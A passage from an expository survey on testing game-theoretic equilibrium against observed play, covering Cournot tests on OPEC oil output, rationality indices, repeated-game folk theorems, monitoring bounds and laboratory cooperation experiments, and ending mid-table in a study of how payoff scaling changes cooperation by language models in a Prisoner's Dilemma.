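Economic theory can supply the structure instead. In the Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and all sell at one price that depends on total output. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, asked whether price and output figures could come from such a game when the observer knows neither the firms' costs nor the demand curve. A firm that maximises profit produces until its margin, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), equals its output times the steepness of demand. Since all firms face the same demand, margin divided by output must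 be the same for every firm. Almost any data can meet this requirement alone, so the test also assumes that a firm's marginal cost never falls as its output rises.

In one example, the price is 10 when firm i produces 50 and firm j produces 100, and 4 when they produce 60 and 110. In a Cournot equilibrium, the margin between price and marginal cost, divided by output, is the same for both firms. At the price of 10, firm j's margin is at most 10, so this ratio is at most 0.1. Firm i's margin is then at most 5, so its marginal cost is at least 5 when it produces 50. The model assumes that marginal cost doesn't fall as output rises, so firm i's marginal cost is also at least 5 when it produces 60, which is above the price of 4. Under this assumption, no cost functions and demand curves can make both observations Cournot equilibria.

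Carvajal and his co-authors applied the test to monthly crude oil production from January 1973 to April 2009, for 12 members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and 7 other countries. They made a data set from every combination of a few countries over a few consecutive months. They kept the periods short because costs are then less likely to change. For pairs of OPEC members over three months, this gave 28,644 data sets, of which 8,138 failed the test. The table gives the share that failed for different group sizes.

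| Window | OPEC, 2 countries | OPEC, 3 | OPEC, 6 | Others, 2 countries | Others, 3 | Others, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 28% | 54% | 89% | 44% | 75% | 99% |
| 6 months | 65% | 89% | 100% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| 12 months | 90% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The rejection rates have to rise with the size of the data set, because a single inconsistent subset makes the whole set fail. The test can reject real data, but a rejection does not identify which assumption is wrong. The test treats the production figures as exact, so measurement error may account for many of the failures. The countries may also have been playing a repeated game, in which one country's output today affects a rival's output next month.

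Failing the test also doesn't establish collusion, and passing doesn't rule it out. Carvajal and colleagues show that every set of price and output figures is consistent with firms that jointly maximise their total profit. If all the firms have the same very low cost per barrel, the observer can always draw demand curves under which the observed total outputs would maximise a monopolist's profit. Sprumont found something similar for two players who choose a single outcome in each game. Whenever Nash equilibrium can explain their choices, so can an agreement to choose only outcomes where neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

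### One game repeated unchanged

A record of a single repeated game usually lacks the variation these tests need to detect inconsistent choices. A shopper with the same prices and the same budget every day cannot violate the generalised axiom even if she spends the whole budget at random. Every bundle she buys costs the same, so she never reveals a strict preference.

*The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) measures how complicated a two-player game has to be to explain the data. The measure is the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff tables, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. A zero-sum game has rank zero. To exclude constant payoffs, the paper requires each observed outcome to be a strict equilibrium, from which a player would lose by deviating. When the available actions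 vary, some data sets with n strategies per player can only come from games whose rank grows at least in proportion to √n. When the available actions stay the same, a game of rank one can explain any data that some game can explain. The running example has rank two for every α, but nobody could infer this from records of the game played with the same available actions throughout.

A record of endless mutual cooperation fits an even simpler game. Suppose a lone cooperator gains 1, a lone defector loses 1, and both players get 0 if they make the same choice. Cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does, although their interests are exactly opposed. The players may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an observer who assumes one-shot equilibrium cannot distinguish it from this game.

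Even if the game stays the same, the record can contradict a strict one-shot equilibrium if a player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects against the same action. But players who randomise or respond to earlier rounds may do this in equilibrium. In an infinitely repeated game, every finite record of play may be consistent with some repeated-game equilibrium, as the next section explains.

An observer who wants a real test therefore has to find or create changes in prices, constraints or available actions while the players' preferences stay the same. But Barman and colleagues show that if the restricted games are all either nested or entirely separate, with one equilibrium in each, a zero-sum game can explain the results. A regulator who gradually lowers a price cap creates only nested games. Adding a price floor in some months would create partly overlapping games, which are the only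 kind that can rule out pure conflict between the owners.

### Power and near-misses

Passing a test is weak evidence for the theory if almost any agent would pass. The test's power is the probability that an agent who does not behave as the theory says will fail it. Such an agent is usually modelled as choosing at random. The observer draws a random choice from each budget or action set that the real agent faced, runs the test on those choices, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that fail is the estimate of the test's power.

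A shopper who has a budget of 5 on each of two days, with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), and picks a point at random on each budget line will pass the test eight times out of nine. The choices conflict only if each bundle costs less than 5 at the other day's prices. That is true of a third of the bundles on each line, so the probability of failing is 1/9. If one budget line lay entirely inside the other, nobody could fail. An observer who sets the prices can choose them to catch more agents who are not maximising, and Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm that adjusts them step by step to do this. When the observer sees the purchases with some error, his version of the test finds the smallest relaxation of Afriat's inequalities that the data satisfy. The test rejects only if errors alone would rarely require so large a relaxation, which limits how often a true maximiser fails.

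People make occasional mistakes, and a single mistake can make a long record fail the test. Krishnamurthy describes several indices that measure how serious a failure is. The table applies them to the shopper who bought (1, 2) and then (2, 1).

| Index | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | The largest share of every budget that can count in comparisons without a contradiction | 0.8 |
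| Varian | The same, but with a separate share for each purchase, averaged | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 0.5 |
| Minimal cost | The smallest amount of revealed preference to ignore, as a share of all spending | 0.1 |

A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1 on the first three and 0 on the last. The Houtman–Maks index ignores the size of a mistake. If each rejected bundle had cost 4.99 instead of 4, the Houtman–Maks index would still be 0.5, while the Afriat index would rise to 0.998. The Afriat index is the easiest to compute, because the observer can try one share after another. The other three are NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large data set.

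An index score, like the result of the test itself, needs to be compared with what random choice would produce. With these two budgets, a shopper who chose at random would have an average Afriat index of about 0.98. A real shopper who scored 0.95 would therefore be below the random average, even though that score might look almost perfectly rational.

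## What repeated-game equilibrium rules out

A round-by-round test can wrongly reject equilibrium play, so an observer might instead assume that the players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole repeated game. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, this assumption excludes almost nothing. In most games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fits every finite record of play. It starts to exclude records once the observer also knows the players' patience, the game's final round, or how well the players can observe each other's actions.

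### The folk theorem for payoffs

The folk theorem is a family of results about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version for players who discount the future. If two players can reach a pair of average payoffs by mixing the outcomes of the stage game, and each gets more than their minmax payoff, then for every δ close enough to 1 some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them exactly those averages. In the running example at α = 1, one player could average 1.4 per round while the other averages 0.1.

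The proof uses strategies in which the players follow a path of play that gives the chosen average payoffs. If either deviates, each holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the path. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment has to be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that a player would rather complete it than restart it.

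In the running example, the punishment is mutual defection. With α = 1 and a punishment of two rounds, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62. Under the grim strategy the threshold was 0.5.

With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, each of three players picks one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4, however patient they are. All three always get the same payoff, so the others cannot punish a deviator without hurting themselves just as much. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore require that the players'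 payoffs can vary independently, which allows the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.

### From payoffs to actions

An observer can see only a finite sequence of actions, never the average payoffs of an infinite game. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) restated the folk theorem in terms of these sequences. He proved that any such sequence can occur at the start of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and the game meets either of two conditions.

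The Dimensionality Condition is Fudenberg and Maskin's requirement that payoffs above the minmax level can vary independently across players. The Two-Equilibrium Condition requires an equilibrium in which the players repeat the same actions for ever and, for each player, another equilibrium of this kind that is worse for that player. In Rasmusen's example of a game that meets only the Two-Equilibrium Condition, everyone names a number between 0 and 1. If all the numbers match, each player gets that number as a payoff; otherwise everyone gets nothing. The players' payoffs are always equal, so they can't vary independently, but naming 0.8 for ever and naming 0.3 for ever are both equilibria, and everyone is worse off with 0.3.

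Given a good equilibrium and a bad one, the proof takes three steps:

1. The players follow the observed sequence until it ends.
2. If nobody has deviated, they play the good equilibrium from then on.
3. If anyone deviates, they switch at once to the bad equilibrium and stay there.

Nobody gains by deviating after the switch to the good or the bad equilibrium, because each is subgame-perfect. During the observed sequence, a deviator can gain only a limited amount, and then loses the difference in payoff between the two equilibria in every later round. As δ approaches 1, the total loss grows without limit and eventually exceeds any gain. The argument works for any sequence of actions.

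Rasmusen's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7 each for mutual cooperation, 8 for a lone defector, −2 for a lone cooperator and 0 each for mutual defection. The bad equilibrium is permanent defection, and the good one is cooperation under the grim strategy. Cooperation requires 7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, or a discount factor δ of at least 0.125, so even very impatient players can sustain it.

He then takes an erratic five-round record. Both players defect, then Row cooperates alone, then Column cooperates alone twice, and then Row cooperates alone again. If they cooperate for ever afterwards, and any deviation leads to permanent defection, this is equilibrium play for sufficiently patient players. The player most tempted to deviate is Column in round three, who is about to lose 2 twice in a row. Column goes through with it if

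−2 − 2δ + 8δ² + 7δ³/(1 − δ) ≥ 0,

which holds for δ of about 0.46 or more. Column's payoff in those two rounds is below the minmax level of 0. Equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because only the value of the whole continuation has to be at least what the player could secure by defecting.

Equilibrium excludes some strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. Tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect in this game. After a single defection by Row, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other, and Column would do better by ignoring the defection and returning to mutual cooperation. But two tit-for-tat players who never defect produce the same record as two grim players, so the observer cannot use this result to reject anything in the record.

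### What a run of exploitation implies about patience

Suppose that in Rasmusen's game one player cooperates against a defector for k rounds, and both then cooperate for ever. The exploited player could defect at the start and get 0 from then on. Accepting the exploitation is at least as good if

−2(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) + 7δᵏ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0, or equivalently δ ≥ (2/9)^(1/k).

The first round is the hardest to accept because the reward is furthest away, so a player who satisfies this condition will also accept the later rounds. The exploiter has no reason to deviate while collecting 8, and will cooperate afterwards because δ exceeds 0.125.

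An observer who has seen only the k rounds doesn't know what reward the player expected, and it may have been better than mutual cooperation. But the exploiter will never accept a continuation worth less than 0, so the exploited player can average at most 70/9, or about 7.78, per round. The last column of the table uses this limit.

| Rounds of exploitation | Lowest δ if mutual cooperation follows | Lowest δ whatever follows |
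|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

So even a hundred rounds of exploitation don't refute equilibrium, but if the assumed payoffs are correct, they imply that the player is very patient. This bound on patience also assumes that the player foresaw the exploitation. If the opponent was randomising, a less patient player could have produced the same record by expecting cooperation each time and being unlucky, though the probability of this is low.

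### A known last round

Equilibrium rules out cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed and commonly known last round. Both players defect in the last round because no later round can reward or punish them. In the round before, they know that their current actions won't affect the last round, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An observer who is sure of the payoffs and of which round is last can therefore reject equilibrium after seeing a single act of cooperation.

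Rasmusen notes that Moreaux proved in 1985 that this unravelling happens in any finitely repeated game whose stage game has only one Nash equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna showed in the same year that finitely repeated games can have many equilibrium outcomes if the stage game has several equilibria, because players can reward earlier cooperation by playing a better equilibrium later. Suppose Rasmusen's game had a third action that paid 3 each if both players took it and −2 each if only one did. Mutual defection and joint use of the third action would both be equilibria of a single round. In a two-round game, the players could cooperate in round one and take the third action in round two, but both defect in round two if either had defected in round one. Defecting in round one would gain a player 1 immediately and lose 3 in round two, so players with δ of at least 1/3 would cooperate.

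A game does not unravel merely because it is certain to end eventually. If it stops with probability 1/8 after each round, it lasts eight rounds on average, but players who reach round eight still expect to play eight rounds, counting that one. If it always stops after eight rounds, the eighth is a one-shot game. Rasmusen adds that the folk theorem also fails if the chance of stopping rises towards 1 over time, as a mortality rate might.

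Unravelling also depends on the players being certain of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin consider a finite game in which each player assigns a small probability to the other being "crazy", meaning committed to a particular rule regardless of payoff. Suppose that in Rasmusen's game, without discounting, each player thinks the other has a 1% chance of being committed to the grim strategy. With n rounds left, a player who cooperates until the other defects expects at least 0.01 × 7n − 0.99 × 2. A player who defects gets at most 8 in total if permanent defection follows. Cooperating is therefore better whenever at least 143 rounds remain, so in a game of 1,000 rounds, two players who are not committed to any rule can cooperate for more than 850.

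Fudenberg and Maskin choose what the crazy player is committed to, and so recover roughly the range of payoffs in the infinite game. They suggest that an analyst could still judge an equilibrium by whether the irrationality it depends on is plausible. An observer who is unsure of the players' payoffs has little reason to assume that the players are sure of them, so a known last round rules out less in practice than the unravelling argument implies.

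### What the players can see of each other

The threats behind the folk theorem work only if players can detect deviations. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that the theorem still holds when players see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions, such as a market price. The main condition is that the signal can distinguish a deviation by one player from a deviation by another. But the proof holds the quality of the signal fixed while δ approaches 1. If the signal is poor relative to the players' patience, equilibrium rules out much more.

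Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a bound that applies to groups of any size. A player's average gain from deviating can be at most

ū·√(δχ²/(1 − δ)),

where ū is the gap between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, and χ² measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals.

Suppose two players in the running example, with α = 1 and δ = 0.9, see only a public signal that is good or bad. The signal is good with probability 0.50 if a player cooperates and 0.49 if that player defects, whatever the other player does. If a player cooperates in a share f of rounds, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily, always defecting instead would gain that player f per round on average, and χ² would be 0.0004f. The payoff gap is 3, so the bound gives f ≤ 0.18√f. The player therefore cooperates in at most about 3% of rounds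 in any equilibrium, whereas the same players could cooperate in every round with perfect monitoring.

In large groups, the amount of information per player also matters. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) starts from a group whose only signal is an alarm that goes off if anyone defects. If nobody makes mistakes, this one bit of information can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But if each of 1,000 players defects by accident 1% of the time, the alarm stays silent in only about one round in 23,000, so a deliberate defection barely changes the chance that it goes off.

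Their general result uses channel capacity, C, which is the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about what the players did in a round. It is never more than the logarithm of the number of possible signals. With N players, every Nash equilibrium is ε-myopic, meaning that the average gain from deviating, across players and rounds, is at most

ε = κ·ū·√(δC/((1 − δ)N)),

where κ gets larger as the players make fewer mistakes. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large. Suppose δ = 0.99, the signal has two values and each player makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a million players, the average gain from deviating is at most about a tenth of the payoff range. With 10,000 players, the bound is roughly the whole range and so excludes nothing.

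The bound is nearly tight. If each player is publicly audited with probability C/N each round, a folk theorem holds as (1 − δ)N log(N)/C approaches 0. In their 2021 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that the extra log(N) arises because every player must be audited about as often as expected, which takes longer in a larger group. Cooperation is much harder to sustain if the only punishment falls on everyone, as a price war does, because 1/(1 − δ) must then be exponentially large relative to N. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 members and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules.

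These bounds limit the average over the whole game, so a short record that departs from myopic play need not violate them. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show that if δ is fixed and the signals reveal little enough about any one player, all equilibria are close to stage-game equilibrium in every round. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for patient players by requiring strategies to remain an equilibrium for all discount factors close enough to 1. When each player gets a separate private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, players in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma play the stage-game equilibrium in every round.

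Another difficulty is that when players agree to randomise, a single defection does not prove cheating. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) has players run a statistical test on each other's actions and switch permanently to punishment if the test rejects the hypothesis that the other is keeping to the agreement. Suppose a player has agreed to cooperate with probability 0.8, and the opponent wants to detect a drop to 0.6. The opponent starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each defection and multiplies it by 0.75 after each cooperation. If the player keeps to the agreement, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The score takes about 30 rounds to reach 20 if the player has dropped to 0.6.

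With tests of this kind, sufficiently patient players can come close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. But this is only a Nash equilibrium, and it holds only against players who deviate in the same way in every round. Capitaine and colleagues' other method tests separate batches of rounds. It deters any deviation and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the players may ignore very unlikely histories. However, it doesn't limit the overall chance of punishing an innocent player. With a 1% false alarm rate per batch, two players who both kept to the agreement would probably start punishing each other within 69 batches. An observer who sees cooperation end permanently therefore can't conclude that somebody cheated.

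Poor monitoring makes equilibrium easier to refute but payoffs harder to infer. If players can't respond to each other's actions, their play reveals no more than one-shot play would. Lee and Stewart showed that repetition can reveal payoffs when players are patient and monitoring is full, but under those same conditions the folk theorem makes almost any record of play consistent with equilibrium.

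### Restricting the patterns of play

Limits on memory exclude some records directly. If each player follows a fixed rule with only three internal states, the pair has nine joint states, so their play must start to repeat within nine rounds. A record that is still irregular after that refutes the limit. *A simple axiomatics of dynamic play in repeated games* (Mathevet, 2012) discusses a model by Abreu and Rubinstein in which players also prefer rules with fewer states when payoffs are equal. In that model, the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks from an area to a few line segments when each player has two actions, but it may not shrink at all when each has three.

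Mathevet's approach resembles revealed preference theory in that he puts conditions on the sequence of play without assuming how the players choose. Individual rationality excludes sequences that give a player less than that player could guarantee alone. Collective intelligence excludes sequences from which the players could drop some rounds and be left with a repeating pattern that both strictly prefer. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, and 3 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator when only one defects. If the players repeat a cycle in which one defects alone, then both cooperate, then the other defects alone, each averages 5/3. They could get 2 by keeping only the cooperative rounds, so the cycle violates collective intelligence. Permanent mutual defection satisfies individual rationality, and it also satisfies collective intelligence because dropping rounds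 would leave both players' averages unchanged.

When players discount the future, Mathevet applies the conditions only to the actions that keep recurring in the long run, since early mistakes would otherwise count as violations. No finite record can then violate the conditions, so an observer has to decide that play has settled down before testing them. Mathevet (2018), in *An axiomatization of plays in repeated games*, makes the narrower prediction that players settle into either repeating a Nash equilibrium of the stage game or switching between two outcomes that they rank in opposite ways, with both players changing action each time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this allows only mutual defection or taking turns exploiting each other. Mathevet reports supporting evidence from experiments, but stable mutual cooperation would count against the prediction.

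### Whether the theory can be refuted

Rasmusen concluded that some models of infinitely repeated games are empty because they have no observable implications. He wanted an analyst who explains behaviour by an equilibrium to show why the players would be in that one rather than one of the many others, though he didn't propose abandoning the models. Pointing out that the equilibrium exists is not enough, since any behaviour would be consistent with some equilibrium.

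But his theorem takes the record as given and shows that some δ is high enough to fit it. If the observer knows δ and the payoffs beforehand, many records are impossible. In Rasmusen's game, cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by at least 1, and the future can be worth at most 7.78 per round, so no player with δ below 0.11 cooperates in equilibrium. At δ = 0.9, a player may accept 15 rounds of foreseen exploitation but not 16. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, worked out the equilibrium payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma at its critical discount factor, which shows that the theory can give definite results once δ is given.

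This reply is correct, but it helps least when the observer is trying to infer the payoffs. An experimenter can roughly fix δ by setting the chance of another round, but can set only the monetary payoffs, not the utilities. Suppose a player with δ = 0.9 accepts 20 rounds of exploitation. This refutes equilibrium if each round lowers the player's utility by 2, but if the loss is only 0.5, equilibrium allows up to 26 rounds. The observed play therefore rules out only the combination of equilibrium, δ = 0.9 and a loss of 2 per round.

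When inferring utilities, it usually makes sense to assume equilibrium and let the payoffs vary to fit the observed play. Each value of the discount factor δ then restricts which payoffs are possible. That restriction is only as reliable as the evidence about δ, which has to come from outside the record of play.

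## Separating the structure of the interaction from the size of the payoffs

An observer who can change the game can gather the outside evidence about δ that the record lacks, by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the player's choices change. A player who cooperates because the game will probably continue should stop when it is about to end, while one who cooperates out of concern for the partner should keep cooperating. Neither has a reason to choose differently if the experimenter states the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars.

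### Changing one feature at a time

The structure of a game is everything an equilibrium prediction depends on, including the ratios between payoff differences, the chance of another round, what the players can see and whom they meet. The size of the payoffs is only their common unit. Multiplying every utility by 100 or adding 5 to each is a positive affine transformation, so it doesn't change the structure. Raising only the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 2.5 changes the ratios, and therefore the structure, by making defection more tempting relative to mutual cooperation.

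To compare motives, suppose the running example's payoffs at α = 1 are in dollars, and a player's utility is their own dollars plus w times their partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + w and defecting is worth 2 − w. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −1 + 2w and defecting is worth 0. In both cases, the player prefers to cooperate when w is above 1/2 and is indifferent when w is exactly 1/2. An altruist with w = 0.6 therefore cooperates even with a partner who always defects, and even if δ is 0. A selfish player with w = 0 and δ = 0.9 cooperates with a grim partner but has no reason to cooperate with one who always defects.

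The table shows what each of these players does in the first round with a grim partner, or in the last round if the experimenter has announced which round is last.

| Change to the game | Patient and selfish (δ = 0.9, w = 0) | Impatient and altruistic (δ = 0, w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Multiply every payoff by 100 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Add 5 to every payoff | Cooperates | Cooperates |
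| Raise the lone defector's payoff to 2.5 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Cut the chance of another round to 0.25 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Announce that this round is the last | Defects | Cooperates |
| Bring in a stranger every round | Defects | Cooperates |
| Replace the partner with a computer program | Cooperates | Defects |

Multiplying the payoffs or adding a constant tests whether the player responds to what the payoffs are worth rather than to the numbers that express them. Both explanations assume that the player does, so the test can't distinguish between these two players.

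### How confident a player must be

Both players in the table know that their partner is grim, but most players have to guess. Suppose a selfish player thinks the partner follows the grim strategy with probability p and otherwise always defects. By following the grim strategy too, the player earns 1/(1 − δ) from a grim partner and loses 1 to a defector in the first round. By always defecting, the player earns 2 from a grim partner and 0 from a defector. So the grim strategy is at least as good if

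p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p) ≥ 2p, or equivalently p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.75, cooperation is worthwhile only if the player believes that the partner is grim with probability at least 1/3. This threshold is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, the range of beliefs under which defection is the better choice. Dal Bó and Fréchette used it in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* to measure how well cooperation withstands doubts about the partner. Tit-for-tat partners would give the same threshold, because both players' total payoffs in each of these pairings would be the same as with a grim partner.

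Multiplying the payoffs by 100 multiplies every term of the inequality by 100, so the threshold stays at 1/3. Adding 5 to each payoff adds 5/(1 − δ) to both sides and also changes nothing, provided the players' actions don't affect how long the game lasts. Other changes do move the threshold:

- Raising δ to 0.9 lowers it to 1/9.
- Raising the lone defector's payoff to 2.5 raises it to 0.4.
- Lowering the lone cooperator's payoff to −3 raises it to 0.6.

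The loss from cooperating alone matters here because the player isn't sure that the partner is playing grim trigger. If the player were certain of that, the loss wouldn't affect their choice.

An experimenter can directly change the money a player earns, but not the player's utilities. If a player's utility is the square root of the dollars earned in each round, multiplying the dollars by 100 multiplies every utility by 10 and leaves the threshold unchanged, but adding a constant to every payoff changes it. If mutual cooperation pays this player $2, lone cooperation nothing, lone defection $3 and mutual defection $1, the threshold at δ = 0.75 is 0.52. Adding $100 to every payoff lowers it to about 0.33, because the square root function is almost linear between $100 and $103. Adding a constant can therefore reveal a curved utility for money when multiplying would not.

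### How people respond

Experiments with people show strong effects of the game's structure and little effect of the size of the payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game continued, and δ was the chance of another round. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including a few one-shot games, where δ = 0. Subjects played many games and changed partners between them. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round.

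| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Required belief in a grim partner above 1/2 | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Required belief in a grim partner 1/2 or less | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation is much more common where it can be an equilibrium, but about half of experienced subjects still defect there. The required belief explains some of this variation. The next table rescales several games so that mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0, and lists the rate of cooperation in the first round of the seventh game.

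| Lone defector | Lone cooperator | δ | Required belief | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.875 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 70% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 5% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 32% |
| 2 | −8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0% |

The second and third rows have the same payoffs as the running example. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in all seven games, yet cooperation ranges from 0% to 86%. The fit is imperfect, since the game that requires a belief of 0.67 produced more cooperation than the one that requires 0.58, but some of these games had only 20 subjects.

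Experience also affects cooperation. With payoffs of 1.5 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator, the pooled estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so, although they were usually facing someone new. Their payoffs hadn't changed, so they had probably become more optimistic that other people would cooperate. An observer who ignored this would mistake a change in beliefs for a change in utility.

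To test whether the size of the payoffs affected cooperation, Dal Bó and Fréchette added to their analysis the multiplier and the constant that convert each experiment's payoffs to common units. Neither had a statistically significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth game. They also cite an experiment by Kagel and Schley in which stating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference to cooperation. These results cover ordinary laboratory stakes and don't show what people would do if a single round were worth a month's pay.

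Experiments with a known last round mostly support the theory too. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared randomly ending games with fixed-length games that lasted equally long on average. Cooperation was higher when the ending was random. Lugovskyy and colleagues made a similar comparison in a game where subjects contributed to a shared fund. Contributions were no higher with a random ending, but they fell more steeply towards the end when the length was fixed.

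### Concern for the partner or for the future

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, designed a game in which altruism and self-interest can predict different responses when a player is offered a loss. A computer draws a payoff for each of two players. One payoff may be negative, but their sum never is. If both approve, they receive those payoffs, and if either vetoes, both get 0. Over a long game, the players do best by accepting some losses for each other's benefit.

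Suppose a player would lose 15 points while the partner would gain either 80 or 20. An altruist with w = 0.6 accepts in the first case, because 0.6 × 80 is more than 15, and refuses in the second, because 0.6 × 20 is less. A selfish player who expects favours in return accepts any loss up to some maximum, whatever the partner gains. For the experiment's δ of 0.8, Cabral and colleagues calculated that selfish players in the best equilibrium of this kind would accept losses of up to 27 points.

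A simple cut-off on the player's own payoff accounted for about 94% of decisions. Of the 132 students, 98 responded only to their own payoff, while 26 also considered their partner's. Students who kept the same partner for all ten games accepted losses of up to about 19 points on average, compared with 10 to 13 points for those who changed partner after every game. The published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), still concludes that the sacrifices were mainly selfish and forward-looking, but also reports a subtler influence of past kindness.

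A cut-off alone does not prove that a player is thinking ahead, because someone who dislikes vetoing enough to give up 15 points to avoid it would have one too. Cabral and colleagues therefore told some students when the last round had arrived. A dislike of vetoing would still affect choices in that round, even though no favour could be returned later. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, choices moved closer to one-shot play when subjects knew the round was the last. Reuben and Suetens found the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma where subjects chose separately for the case where the round was the last and the case where it wasn't. Few cooperated in a last round even when they knew that their partner was cooperating.

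In *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) compared pairs in a trust game who knew they would meet twice with pairs for whom the second meeting came as a surprise. The surprised pairs could not have been investing in a second meeting when they made their first choices, so a difference in first-round behaviour between the two conditions would point to strategic motives.

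An observer can also measure altruism in a separate game. In a dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say, so giving can't be an investment in future cooperation. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, found that people who gave more also cooperated more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. A likely explanation is that when it can be, selfish people also have a reason to cooperate, so cooperation no longer distinguishes them from altruists. To measure concern for others, an observer should therefore choose a game in which selfish players would defect.

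These findings describe most subjects, but not all. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots, and some still had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Concern for a robot's earnings is an unlikely reason. A habit of cooperating is more plausible, and neither w nor δ represents it.

### Ten payoff scales and five language models

In most of these experiments, the theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its exact size. When the payoffs are multiplied, however, it predicts an effect of exactly zero. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five commercial language models. It extended *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study by many of the same authors that used three models, three payoff scales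 and two languages.

The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it received a penalty of 10 and the defector received none. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Every model played against a copy of itself. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

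All five models violated the prediction. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, with the multiplier in brackets for the lowest and highest values.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) | 8.1 |
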